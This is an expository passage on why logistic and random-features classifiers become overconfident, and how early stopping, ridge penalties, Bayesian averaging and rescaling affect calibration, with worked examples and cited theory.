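Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weights in small steps in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. On separable data it never arrives anywhere, but its path has a simple form. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after $t$ steps

$$w_t = \bar w \,\log t + r_t,$$

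where the remainder $r_t$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The length of the weights therefore grows like $\log t$, and their direction approaches that of $\bar w$. This is the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training case.

Suppose the model correctly classifies two training cases, with logits of 5 and 10 in favour of their labels. Each case's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to $e^{-\text{logit}}$, so the first case contributes about 150 times as much as the second. If the weights double in length, both logits double and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the cases nearest the boundary influence the direction of the weights, and training moves the boundary away from them until it can get no farther.

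The training loss falls like $1/t$, while the direction of the weights converges only like $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the length of the weights. Even with no change in direction, this doubling would raise a predicted probability of 90% for a new case to about 98.8%. Soudry and colleagues also show an example in which Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, approaches a different direction. But any method that drives the log loss to zero on separable data must lengthen the weights without limit.

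As with overlapping classes, the problem can't be detected from the training data. Here, longer weights even fit the training data better, because once every training case is on the correct side of the decision boundary, multiplying the fitted logits by any number above 1 lowers the training loss.

### What happens to the probabilities

The length-and-angle formula for $\Delta_p$ holds for any weight vector, so it applies along the whole path of gradient descent. For a fixed $p$, the average true logit shrinks to zero as $\|\hat w\|$ grows, and only the symmetric noise remains:

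$$\Delta_p \;\to\; p - \mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[\sigma(\|w_\star\|\sin\theta\cdot Z)\bigr] = p - \tfrac12.$$

If the weight vector is very long, only inputs extremely close to the fitted boundary have a logit as small as 2.20, which corresponds to a stated 90%. The true logit of such an input is as likely to be negative as positive, so the event occurs half the time. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) derives the same limit for labels that follow a Gaussian link instead of the sigmoid. In the paper's simulations with 300 inputs, the calibration error at a stated 75% was near 0.25 when the data were separable, which matches the limit.

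As the weights lengthen, nearly every predicted probability moves towards 0 or 1, so average confidence approaches 100%. Lengthening the weights doesn't change accuracy, which depends only on their direction. The gap between average confidence and accuracy, and with it the expected calibration error (ECE), therefore approaches the share of new cases that the model misclassifies.

The table shows both limits for a true weight vector of length 2 and a fitted vector whose cosine with it is 0.7. The fitted vector misclassifies 32.1% of new cases, regardless of its length.

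| Fitted length | Predictions with confidence above 99% | True frequency at a stated 90% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 67.8% | 0.157 |
| 10 | 65% | 55.6% | 0.266 |
| 100 | 96% | 50.6% | 0.316 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 50.1% | 0.321 |

The calibration error approaches 0.40 at a stated confidence of 90% and 0.49 at 99%. Both can exceed the ECE's limit of 0.321 because the ECE weights each confidence level by its share of cases, and the share at any fixed level shrinks to zero. With a fitted length of 100, only about 97 of 10,000 test cases have a confidence between 85% and 95%. Almost all the others have a confidence close to 100% and are right about 68% of the time. The inputs given 99% confidence also change as training continues, from ones far from the boundary at a length of 3 to ones almost on it at a length of 1,000.

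The limit of the ECE can't fall below the error rate of the best possible classifier. In this example, the true weights would misclassify 22% of new cases because the labels are partly random. So a converged model whose weights pointed in exactly the right direction would still be overconfident by 22 percentage points on average.

### Stopping before the fit is perfect

Since the weight vector starts small and grows slowly, stopping gradient descent early is an obvious remedy. Wu and colleagues prove that this can work even with far more features than training examples. They assume Gaussian features with arbitrary correlations and logistic labels, so a linear model can represent the true probabilities. They also assume that the signal has limited strength, so some new examples will always have the less likely label.

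The simpler version of their stopping rule ends training when the training loss falls to the loss that the true weights $w_\star$ have on the same data. As long as the training loss is above the loss of some comparison vector $u$, gradient descent from zero stays within a distance $\|u\|$ of $u$, so its weights are at most twice as long as $u$. Setting $u = w_\star$ therefore limits the length of the weights up to the stopping point. For weights of limited length, the training loss is a good estimate of the loss on new cases, so the stopped model does nearly as well as the true weights. If the true weights are spread over so many inputs that their length is infinite, the rule uses only their most important components and includes more of them as $n$ grows.

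Wu and colleagues show that the expected log loss on new cases (the logistic risk) then approaches its lowest possible value. The predicted probabilities therefore approach the true ones for each input, because the average squared distance between them is at most half the excess log loss. For example, an excess of 0.02 limits the average squared distance to 0.01 and the ECE to ten percentage points.

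Without early stopping, the squared distance stays above a positive constant that depends on the strength of the signal, and the logistic risk grows to infinity because the loss on new cases that the model misclassifies grows in proportion to the length of the weight vector. The bound on squared distance alone doesn't rule out a low ECE, but on separable data the ECE also stays high because it tends to the test error.

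Their simulation had 1,000 cases and 2,000 inputs. The variance of the $i$-th input was $1/i^2$, and the true weights were 1 for the first 100 inputs and 0 for the rest. During gradient descent, both the excess logistic risk and the excess error rate became small, then grew again as the model began to fit every label. Even the true rule would misclassify about 29% of new cases, so the ECE of the converged model would be at least 29 points.

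### Rescaling can't repair the direction

The rising error rate in the simulation matters because it doesn't depend on the length of the weights. Dividing all of a converged model's logits by a constant would shorten its weights but leave its classifications unchanged.

Wu and colleagues prove that fitting all the training labels can lead to a large excess error, whichever method finds the rule. They consider problems with slightly more inputs than cases ($d$ of order $n\ln n$) in which the signal involves only a few directions. Every rule that fits all the labels then has an excess error of at least order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving this lower bound requires quadrupling $\ln n$, for example by going from a thousand cases to a trillion. Early stopping needs only polynomially many cases to reach a given excess error. For instance, if the input variances fall like $1/i^2$ and the true weights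 have finite length, its excess error is at most of order $n^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so eight times as many cases halve the bound.

Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, find a similar gap without assuming the signal involves only a few directions. In their model, each class is a Gaussian cloud and a fixed share of the labels is flipped at random. For several common patterns of input variance, they show that no method can reduce the excess error at a faster rate than early stopping does. This guarantee covers only the classifications. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the true probability of either label always lies between 10% and 90%, but a logistic model can report any probability between 0% and 100%. Early stopping can therefore find a nearly optimal boundary even if the reported probabilities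 aren't exactly right.

A rule that fits noisy labels can still be accurate. Wu and colleagues cite work on benign overfitting, which describes high-dimensional problems where the maximum-margin rule classifies new cases well. In those problems the converged model may be a good classifier, but its unscaled probabilities still go to 0 and 1.

### Early stopping resembles a ridge penalty

A ridge penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the training loss, so the best fit $u_\lambda$ is finite even when the data are separable. Early stopping limits the length of the weights without changing the loss, and Wu and colleagues bound the difference between its solution and $u_\lambda$. They match $t$ steps of size $\eta$ with the penalty $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, so 100 steps of size 0.1 correspond to $\lambda = 0.1$.

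The proof takes two inequalities. Write $\widehat L$ for the training loss. The bound that keeps gradient descent near a comparison vector, applied to $u_\lambda$, gives

$$\widehat L(w_t) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w_t-u_\lambda\|^2 \le \widehat L(u_\lambda) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|u_\lambda\|^2 .$$

Since $u_\lambda$ minimises the penalised loss, which curves upward at least as fast as the penalty, we also have

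$$\widehat L(u_\lambda) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|u_\lambda\|^2 \le \widehat L(w_t) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w_t\|^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w_t-u_\lambda\|^2 .$$

Together they imply $\|w_t - u_\lambda\| \le \|w_t\|/\sqrt2$. The angle between the two solutions is therefore at most 45 degrees, and the early-stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the ridge weights. These bounds hold at every step for any smooth convex loss if the step size is small enough.

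These bounds are too loose to infer one method's calibration from the other's. Where the ridge model reports 90%, a model whose weight vector has the same direction but 0.585 times the length reports 78%, and one with 3.415 times the length reports 99.9%. Late in training, the distance between suitably matched solutions on the two paths tends to zero if the cases nearest the maximum-margin boundary span all the training inputs, even though both solutions grow without limit. Wu and colleagues also construct a two-case dataset that violates this condition and for which the distance grows to infinity.

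### Choosing when to stop

Nobody can apply the theorem's stopping rule directly, because it depends on the unknown true weights. Wu and colleagues say their result should be read as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time. Buna and colleagues stop training when the fitted weights reach four times the length of the ideal weights, which is also unknown. They describe their stopping time as an existence result, and add that data-based stopping rules with guarantees are best understood for regression with squared loss, while noisy classification with log loss is harder.

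In practice, the engineer can instead set aside some labelled changes, compute the log loss on them every few steps, and keep the weights with the lowest loss. This held-out loss estimates the logistic risk. The minimum risk is unknown, but it is the same at every step, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the path contains a good stopping point, as the theorem predicts, the engineer should be able to find one nearly as good with a large enough held-out set. The drawback is that the model trains on fewer cases.

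Soudry and colleagues advise watching the held-out error rate instead of the held-out loss, because the loss can rise while the classifications are still improving. In one image network, the held-out error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% while the loss more than doubled. Their advice is reasonable when an engineer needs only the predicted class, but when the engineer needs probabilities, the rising loss is a sign that the model's confident mistakes are getting more confident.

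*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the held-out loss into calibration error and refinement error, the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the probabilities. The two can improve at different times, and the paper argues that the training step with the lowest total loss is usually best for neither. It proposes applying temperature scaling to the held-out predictions after each pass through the training data, stopping where the rescaled loss is lowest, and using the rescaled model.

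For two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, Berta and colleagues prove that rescaling a linear model's weights removes all of its calibration error, whatever their direction, if the classes are balanced and centred around zero. The stopping time then only needs to be chosen to give a good direction. The example in the table doesn't exactly meet these conditions, but shrinking its fitted weights to a length of about 1 would bring the predicted probabilities to within about one percentage point of the true frequencies. The rescaled model would still misclassify 32% of new cases, compared with 22% for the true weights.

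Berta and colleagues tested the method on neural networks and boosted decision trees. Stopping on the rescaled loss helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows. The results were noisier and less clear on smaller datasets, where it is hardest to spare data for a held-out set.

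## Shrinking the weights with a ridge penalty

Like early stopping, a ridge penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ limits the length of the weight vector. As the strength $\lambda$ increases from zero, a typical model goes from overconfident to nearly calibrated to underconfident.

### What the penalty does to length and direction

At the minimum of the penalised loss, the pull of the training data on the weights balances the pull of the penalty towards zero:

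$$\lambda\,\hat w = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \hat p_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the fitted probability for training case $i$. A stronger penalty can never produce a longer weight vector. Suppose $a$ is the best vector under a weak penalty and $b$ the best under a strong one. Moving from $a$ to $b$ must be worthwhile under the strong penalty but not under the weak one. The two penalties differ only in how much they reward a shorter vector, so $b$ can't be longer than $a$.

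The penalty changes the direction of the weights much less than their length. Under a very strong penalty, all the weights are close to zero, so every $\hat p_i$ is close to one half. The sum then points from the average input of one class towards the average input of the other (for balanced classes), which is a reasonable guess at the true direction. In the earlier case of ten training examples per weight and a true length of 2.24, the vector fitted without a penalty has length 2.82 and its cosine with the truth is 0.93. As the penalty grows without limit, the length falls to zero, but the cosine only falls to about 0.89. A moderate penalty can even improve the direction, because it suppresses some of the noise in the weights.

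Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, worked out the values between these extremes. They extended Sur and Candès's three equations to penalised training in the proportional limit. A general penalty requires six equations, which reduce to three for ridge. Their solution gives the sizes of the signal and noise in the fitted weights, and therefore the weights' length and their angle to the true weights. The penalised equations also cover separable data, where the unpenalised ones have no solution.

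With correlated inputs, or inputs of unequal variance, the penalty also turns the average weight vector away from the true one. In a model that Berta and colleagues analyse, the penalty multiplies the average weight on an input with variance $v$ by a factor proportional to $v/(v+c)$, where $c$ depends on the penalty. Suppose two inputs have equal true weights, variances of 4 and 0.25, and $c = 1$. The factors are then proportional to 0.8 and 0.2, which turns the vector by 31 degrees. The second input hardly varies, so it contributes little to the logit, and the correlation between the fitted and true logits within each class is still 0.98. For inputs like these, this correlation replaces $\cos\theta$ in the calibration error.

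Massa, Jonker and Coolen (2022), in *Penalization-induced shrinking without rotation in high dimensional GLM regression*, show how to avoid the rotation. They penalize the variance of the fitted logits instead of the squared length of the weights. The average fitted vector then keeps the true direction, and the penalty strength affects only its length. The ideal version requires the true covariance of the inputs. A version that uses the sample covariance breaks down as the number of inputs approaches the number of cases. They aim to estimate the weights without bias, but unbiased weights aren't enough for calibration.

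### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Because the direction changes little, we can study the penalty's effect by holding the angle fixed and changing only the length. In the worked example, the true weight vector has length 2, the fitted one has length 2.5, and the cosine between them is 0.9. The model's accuracy is about 74% at every length, since shrinking the vector doesn't move its decision boundary.

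| Fitted length | True frequency at a stated 90% | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 79.9% | 81% |
| 2 | 85.0% | 78% |
| 1.8 | 87.4% | 76% |
| 1.58 | 90.2% | 74% |
| 1.2 | 95.1% | 70% |

The model is almost perfectly calibrated at a length of about 1.58. At a length of 1.2 it is underconfident, and events it gives a 90% probability happen about 95% of the time.

The calibrated vector is shorter than the true one for two reasons. First, the true vector extends only $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ units along the fitted direction, so a fitted vector of length 2 gives logits that are too large on average. At length 1.8, the fitted logit equals the average true logit. Second, the true logits vary around that average, so a fitted vector of length 1.8 is still overconfident by 2.6 points at a stated 90%.

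The sigmoid is close in shape to the cumulative distribution of a Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\sqrt{8/\pi} \approx 1.6$. This gives a simple approximation for the calibrated length:

$$\|\hat w\| \approx \frac{\|w_\star\|\cos\theta}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\|w_\star\|^2\sin^2\theta}} = \frac{1.8}{1.14} \approx 1.58.$$

At this length, stated probabilities of 60%, 75%, 90% and 99% are each within half a percentage point of the true frequency. The calibrated vector gets shorter as the fitted direction gets further from the true one. Its length is about 1.04 when the cosine between the two directions is 0.7, and 0.68 when the cosine is 0.5. If the two directions are perpendicular, the calibrated length is zero and the stated probability is 50% for every case.

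These values depend on how the inputs are distributed. Berta and colleagues assume that each class forms its own Gaussian cluster, and in their model the calibrated length is exactly $\|w_\star\|\cos\theta$, which would be 1.8 here. The two classes there are also separated along the directions that the fitted weights miss, so the missing part of the logit tends to have the same sign as the fitted part. This exactly offsets the flattening of the sigmoid.

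Too strong a penalty makes the model underconfident. As the length of the weight vector goes to zero, every reported probability approaches 50%. The few cases still given a probability of 90% are extreme ones in which the event is almost certain, so the calibration error at level $p$ tends to $p-1$, a limit that Clarté and colleagues also derive. In the worked example, the expected calibration error (ECE) tends to 24 points, the difference between 74% accuracy and 50% confidence.

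*Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026) reports a penalised logistic model for diagnosing glaucoma whose calibration slope (the best multiplier for its logits) was 2.43. Multiplying the logits by 2.43 changes a predicted probability of 75% to about 94%. The paper attributes the high slope entirely to the penalty. It warns that such shrinkage can make a model appear flawed under the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed numbers of events in groups of similar predictions.

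Someone who acts on the probabilities needs to know whether the slope holds for new patients, regardless of whether the error comes from the penalty or from the model's form. On its own training data, a ridge model always has a slope above 1, because the penalty keeps the weights so short that lengthening them would still lower the training loss. The length of 1.58 in the table would look underconfident on the training cases although it is right for new ones, so the engineer needs held-out cases to judge a penalty.

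### A predictor that is calibrated by construction

If no single weight vector can be trusted, one can instead average the predictions of all the plausible ones. Clarté and colleagues compare ridge-penalised logistic regression with this ideal in the proportional limit. After rescaling, their inputs are standard Gaussian and the true weight vector $w_\star$ has length 1 and a random direction. The label is 1 if $w_\star^\top x + \tau\xi$ is positive, where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. The true probability of label 1 is therefore $\Phi(w_\star^\top x/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Even someone who knew the true weights would misclassify 14.8% of cases at $\tau = 0.5$ and 35.2% at $\tau = 2$.

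For the penalised logistic model they derive

$$\Delta_p = p - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p)/\|\hat w\|}{\sqrt{\sin^2\theta+\tau^2}}\right).$$

The numerator is the average true score $w_\star^\top x$ among inputs with the stated probability $p$. The denominator combines the two sources of uncertainty about the label, the part of the true score that the fitted weights miss ($\sin^2\theta$) and the label noise ($\tau^2$). The formula needs no average over $Z$, unlike the one for logistic labels, because the sum of two independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian. The penalty enters only through the length and the angle, which solve a small set of equations in $\lambda$, $\tau$ and $n/d$. (The fitted sigmoid doesn't match the Gaussian link that generated the labels, which leaves some error even with unlimited data.)

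The Bayes-optimal predictor starts with a prior distribution over the true weights, updates it on the training data, and averages the predicted probability over the resulting posterior. Clarté and colleagues prove that this predictor has zero calibration error at every confidence level.

1. Let $\hat w_B$ be the average weight vector under the posterior, and let $q$ be its squared length. Given the data, the true vector is statistically like any other draw from the posterior, so its inner product with $\hat w_B$ also tends to $q$.
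2. Consider all inputs with the same score $s = \hat w_B^\top x$. Their true scores are Gaussian with mean $(q/q)\,s = s$ and variance $1-q$. Adding the label noise, the label is 1 with probability $\Phi\bigl(s/\sqrt{1-q+\tau^2}\bigr)$.
3. Averaging over the posterior gives the same expression, so the predictor reports the true frequency.

The identity in the first step means that $\hat w_B$ is exactly as long as the part of the true vector that lies along it. The predictor then divides the score by a larger number to allow for the remaining uncertainty. In the worked example, the same two corrections reduced the length from 2 to 1.8 and then to 1.58.

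An approximate message passing algorithm computes these probabilities efficiently when there are many inputs. But it requires the noise level and the distribution of the true weights, which engineers rarely know.

Even this knowledge isn't enough if the engineer keeps only one weight vector. For logistic labels, one value of $\lambda$ makes the ridge solution the most probable vector under the posterior. Clarté and colleagues find that this model is overconfident and has a higher ECE than models tuned in either of the usual ways, both of which shrink the weights more. Using only the most probable vector ignores how much predictions differ among the many plausible vectors.

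### Choosing the penalty by error or by loss

In practice, engineers fit the model with several penalties and compare the results on held-out cases by error rate or log loss. The error rate is the same in all five rows of the table, but the log loss also depends on the length of the weights.

Clarté and colleagues calculate the penalty that minimizes error and the penalty that minimizes loss. At $\tau = 0.5$, the resulting error rates differ by about one case in 10,000. The calibration differs much more. At 75% confidence, the loss-minimizing penalty leaves the model considerably less overconfident than the error-minimizing one for most combinations of noise and sample size. With few cases per input, the loss-minimizing penalty can make the model mildly underconfident. When both the noise and the number of cases per input are large, the error-minimizing penalty gives the less overconfident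 model.

The reversal occurs with the Gaussian link. When Clarté and colleagues generate the labels with a sigmoid instead, the penalty chosen by loss gives the lower ECE. Choosing the penalty by loss is therefore a sensible default for anyone who needs probabilities, since it barely reduces accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee the better-calibrated model.

### Better calibration with more scatter

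Clarté and colleagues also measure how much the Bayes-optimal probability, the best anyone could achieve with the same training data, varies among cases with the same stated probability. At a stated 75%, it varies more when the penalty is chosen by loss than when it is chosen by error, even where choosing by loss gives better calibration. They warn that choosing by loss therefore doesn't necessarily give better probabilities for individual cases.

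Suppose the engineer has two monitors and looks at the changes that each rates 90% likely to be harmless. For the first monitor, the best achievable probability is 85% for every one of these changes, so the monitor is overconfident by five points. For the second, it is 98% for two thirds of the changes and 74% for the rest, which averages to 90%, so the monitor is calibrated. Checking a change by hand is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 20%. An engineer who relies on the first monitor is therefore right to skip the check on all of these changes, while one who relies on the second wrongly skips it on a third of them.

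The greater scatter largely follows from the angle $\theta$ between the ridge weights and the true weights. Among inputs with the same fitted logit, the variance of the Bayes-optimal score is $q - \cos^2\theta$, and the penalty doesn't affect $q$. Minimising the error rate means maximising $\cos\theta$, so the ridge penalty with the lowest error also gives the smallest variance. Any penalty that gives a worse direction increases the variance, even if the new length of the weights improves calibration on average.

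The true probability varies much more than the Bayes-optimal one, because no method can recover the exact weights from limited data. With ten cases per input and $\tau = 0.5$, logistic regression without a penalty misclassifies 17.4% of new cases, compared with 17.3% for the Bayes-optimal predictor and 14.8% for the true weights. In this example, the lack of data affects accuracy much more than the choice of method does.

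### One penalty for two jobs

Calibration and scatter conflict because a single number, $\lambda$, sets both the length and the direction of the weights. Bai and colleagues noted in 2021 that the best penalties for accuracy and calibration may differ, and Berta and colleagues later worked out the difference for their two-cluster model. Refinement error, the loss that remains after the best rescaling, depends only on the direction of the weights, and calibration error is zero when their length matches $\|w_\star\|\cos\theta$. As with stopping times, the two errors are usually lowest at different values of $\lambda$.

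Whether calibration error or refinement error is lowest at the stronger penalty depends on the inputs. If most inputs are about equally informative, calibration error is lowest at the stronger penalty. A penalty chosen to give the weights the best direction then leaves them too long, which makes the model overconfident. This fits the results of Clarté and colleagues, who used inputs with equal variance and found, in their experiments with logistic labels, that minimizing loss took a stronger penalty than minimizing classification error. If a few informative inputs are hidden among many poor ones, which Berta and colleagues suggest may be the case in genomics, the order is reversed, and finding the best direction requires so much shrinkage that the model becomes underconfident.

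Berta and colleagues propose choosing the stopping time by the held-out loss after rescaling, and the same method works for choosing the penalty. By the variance argument above, this should also keep the scatter close to the lowest possible with a ridge penalty. The reduction in log loss is often small. In one example with two cases per input and a best possible error rate of 10%, the theory predicts a 2% reduction, and simulations with 2,000 cases closely match the predicted error curves. Where the two optima are far apart, the predicted reduction reaches 25%.

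## Adding parameters while the data stay the same

A plain logistic model has one weight per input, so adding parameters means adding inputs. An engineer with 400 reviewed changes, each described by 200 numbers, therefore can't use results about $d/n$ to determine whether a larger network would be more overconfident than a smaller one. That requires a model in which the number of parameters $p$ can vary while the number of cases $n$ and the number of inputs $d$ stay the same.

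### The random features model

The random features model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting values. The first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a $p \times d$ matrix $F$ of independent Gaussian numbers, then applies a fixed curved function $\phi$ to each of the $p$ results. Training adjusts only the $p$ weights $\theta$ of the second layer, and the model reports

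$$\hat f(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \phi(Fx)}{\sqrt p}\right).$$

This is still logistic regression, but on $p$ random features instead of the $d$ inputs.

In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) solve the model in the limit where $n$, $d$ and $p$ grow together at fixed ratios. The inputs are Gaussian, and the true logit is a weighted sum of them with a standard deviation of 1. They add label noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to this logit before applying the sigmoid. Their main example has two cases per input, like the engineer's dataset. Even someone who knew the true weights would misclassify 33.2% of new cases.

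The features aren't Gaussian, because $\phi$ is curved. But in this limit the model behaves as if each feature were a random weighted sum of the inputs plus independent Gaussian noise. From this equivalence we can calculate how much of the true logit the features miss. For 200 inputs and the function that Clarté and colleagues use (the error function), the results are:

| Parameters | Share of the true logit's variance that the features miss |
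|---|---|
| 100 | 57% |
| 200 | 26% |
| 400 | 8% |
| 800 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 1% |

Extra parameters therefore give the model more freedom to fit chance outcomes in the training labels, and also let it represent the same 200 inputs more completely. Adding dimensions to plain logistic regression is different, because each new input also adds a new true weight to estimate.

### A peak where the model first fits every label

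With almost no penalty, the model is overconfident at every size. For predictions made with 75% confidence, the calibration error rises as the number of parameters grows, peaks where the model first fits every training label, and then falls. At the peak the error is 0.25, so events given a probability of 75% happen only half the time.

The test error peaks at the same place. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the model grows. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues had already derived it for logistic regression on random features in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020).

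The peak comes well before the model has as many parameters as cases. Since the features behave like Gaussian inputs, Candès and Sur's threshold for separable data applies to them, with $p$ in place of $d$. For a signal of this strength, the threshold lies between 0.44 and 0.5 parameters per case. With 400 cases, the worst choice would be between 176 and 200 random features.

Two things go wrong at this threshold, the first of which is the direction of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model with just enough freedom to fit the sample can be extremely sensitive to noise. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) gives a geometric description, in which the weight vectors that fit the data perfectly first appear at this threshold as a marginal, low-dimensional set. Because there is almost no room for the weights to vary within this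 set, a few unlikely labels can largely determine their direction. With more parameters, many directions fit all the labels, and training can find one that depends less on any single case.

Extra features can also reduce the length that the weights need. The margin is the smallest logit that a weight vector of length 1 gives any training case in favour of its label. Just past the threshold, the best possible margin is close to zero. If it is 0.01, the weights need a length of 500 to give every training case a logit of at least 5. If extra features raise the margin to 0.25, a length of 20 is enough.

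The length-and-angle formula shows how this affects calibration. In the random features model, the standard deviation of the fitted logits replaces the length, and their correlation with the true logits replaces the cosine. Suppose the correlation is 0.5. If the fitted logits of new cases have a standard deviation of 10, events the model gives a 75% probability happen 51% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1, they happen 61% of the time. The model is calibrated when the standard deviation is about 0.42.

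### The fall after the peak needs some limit on the weights

Clarté and colleagues describe their unpenalised curve as the limit of a vanishing penalty, but taken literally, this limit can't produce the fall in calibration error at a stated confidence of 75%. Once the model can fit every label, its weights grow without bound as the penalty vanishes, and the calibration error at 75% stays at 0.25 for all larger models. The fall requires a small but fixed penalty, such as the $10^{-4}$ in the paper's appendices. Stopping training after a fixed number of steps should have a similar effect.

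Without any such limit, larger models are still better calibrated on average, because their ECE equals their error rate, which falls past the threshold. But in this example the error rate can't fall below 33.2%, so the model would remain badly overconfident at any size.

### Tuning the penalty removes one peak and leaves the other

When Clarté and colleagues choose the ridge penalty that minimises the test error at each model size, the test error no longer peaks and falls steadily as parameters are added. Choosing the penalty this way doesn't correct the length of the weights. The calibration error still peaks near the threshold, and the model remains overconfident at every size.

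The penalty that minimises the log loss gives better calibration at a slightly higher error rate. Calibration still varies with model size under this penalty, and the model goes from overconfident when small to underconfident as parameters are added.

The general pattern is the same at stated probabilities of 60%, 90% and 95%, but it depends on the data. With ten cases per input and no label noise, the calibration curves at 75% show no double descent, and the tuned methods differ much less in test error. An engineer with plenty of clean data might therefore never see the peak.

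Temperature scaling removes the peak too, leaving a calibration error of about 0.1%. But near the threshold, cases with the same rescaled prediction still differ more in their best achievable probabilities than they do elsewhere, because rescaling doesn't improve the direction of the weights.

### Do more parameters mean more overconfidence?

Clarté and colleagues find that overparameterization can improve calibration when they vary only the number of parameters, $p$, and keep the number of cases, $n$, fixed. Bai and colleagues' formula, in which the calibration error grows like $d/n$, seems to imply the opposite, but Clarté and colleagues point out that it can't separate the number of parameters from the number of dimensions, $d$.

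Below the threshold, the usual worry is correct, and going from 50 to 150 features on the engineer's 400 cases would make a lightly penalised model more overconfident. Past the threshold, going from 200 to 2,000 features would make it less overconfident. With the loss-tuned penalty, the larger model may even be underconfident. The parameter count alone therefore doesn't predict the size of the calibration error or, with a tuned penalty, its direction.

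None of this contradicts Bai and colleagues' theorem, but it does rule out putting a network's parameter count in the place of $d$.

### Averaging over many weight vectors

The Bayes-optimal predictor averages over all plausible weight vectors, which requires knowing how the labels were generated. Empirical Bayes uses an assumed model instead, here a sigmoid for the labels and a Gaussian prior for the weights, and sets the width of the prior from the training data.

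The prior's width can be chosen by maximising the evidence, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over weight vectors drawn from the prior. The evidence is low when the prior is too narrow, because few of its vectors fit the labels, and when it is too wide, because most of its vectors make confident predictions that are wrong. The prior's width plays the same role as the ridge penalty, so maximising the evidence selects a penalty without held-out cases.

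In the main example, empirical Bayes is the best calibrated of the practical methods before rescaling. Its calibration error stays close to zero and changes steadily as parameters are added, with no peak at the threshold. Its test error nearly matches that of a single vector with the loss-tuned penalty, so it is slightly higher than the lowest error a ridge penalty can achieve.

Averaging alone doesn't prevent overconfidence, though. When Clarté and colleagues computed the Bayesian average with the error-tuned penalty, it was overconfident too, and its error rate differed from the single vector's by only about one case in 100,000. The choice of penalty seems to matter at least as much as the averaging.

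*Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar contrast for Gaussian processes, which put a probability distribution directly on functions. When the model is tuned by maximising the evidence, the evidence improves steadily as the input dimension grows. Measures based on cross-validation show double descent. The parallel is only partial, because the paper varies the input dimension and doesn't measure calibration.

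Sampling thousands of weights from a posterior takes a lot of computation. The Laplace approximation avoids this by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the fitted weights. The Gaussian is wider in directions where the training loss curves less sharply. The approximation never changes which class is more probable, so the error rate stays the same, but it always lowers confidence because the sigmoid flattens as it rises. For example, if an input's fitted logit is 2.20 and the approximation gives it a standard deviation of 2, the reported probability drops from 90% to about 80%.

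Lowering a model's confidence improves calibration only if the model was overconfident by about as much as the correction removes. In the main example, the Laplace approximation improves the lightly penalised and error-tuned models but makes the loss-tuned model worse. In a setting with 20 cases per input and a much stronger signal, it produces underconfidence under all three penalties once the model has enough parameters. A likely reason is that when there are more parameters than cases, the training data do not constrain some directions in weight space. Only the penalty adds curvature in those directions, so a small penalty allows the weights a very wide spread.

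Clarté and colleagues conclude that the approximation is an unreliable way to control calibration. Their calculation depends on an unproved conjecture about the curvature of the loss at the fitted weights, but the conjecture closely matched their simulations.

The Gaussian approximation has a related problem in deep networks, where it often underfits the data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis, attributes this to the Gaussian's shape. An overparameterized network's weights can be changed in many ways without changing its predictions, but these changes follow curved paths that a Gaussian doesn't match. The thesis proposes a posterior that varies the weights only in directions where small changes leave the training predictions the same.

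### Networks that learn their features

The theory assumes Gaussian inputs and an untrained first layer. Clarté and colleagues consider the Gaussian assumption reasonable in high dimensions but name the lack of feature learning as a limitation. This limitation is serious because much of a deep network's performance comes from the features it learns. When the number of training examples is proportional to the input dimension, random features can learn at best a linear function.

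Exact theory has since gone slightly beyond random features. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a first layer after a single step of gradient descent. The step adds to the random weights one dominant direction that partly aligns with the true one, and it can make the model considerably more accurate than random features. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) calculates the test error after a larger step, which lets the network learn nonlinear functions along that direction. Both papers fit the second layer with squared loss and study prediction error, so they don't show what happens to calibration.

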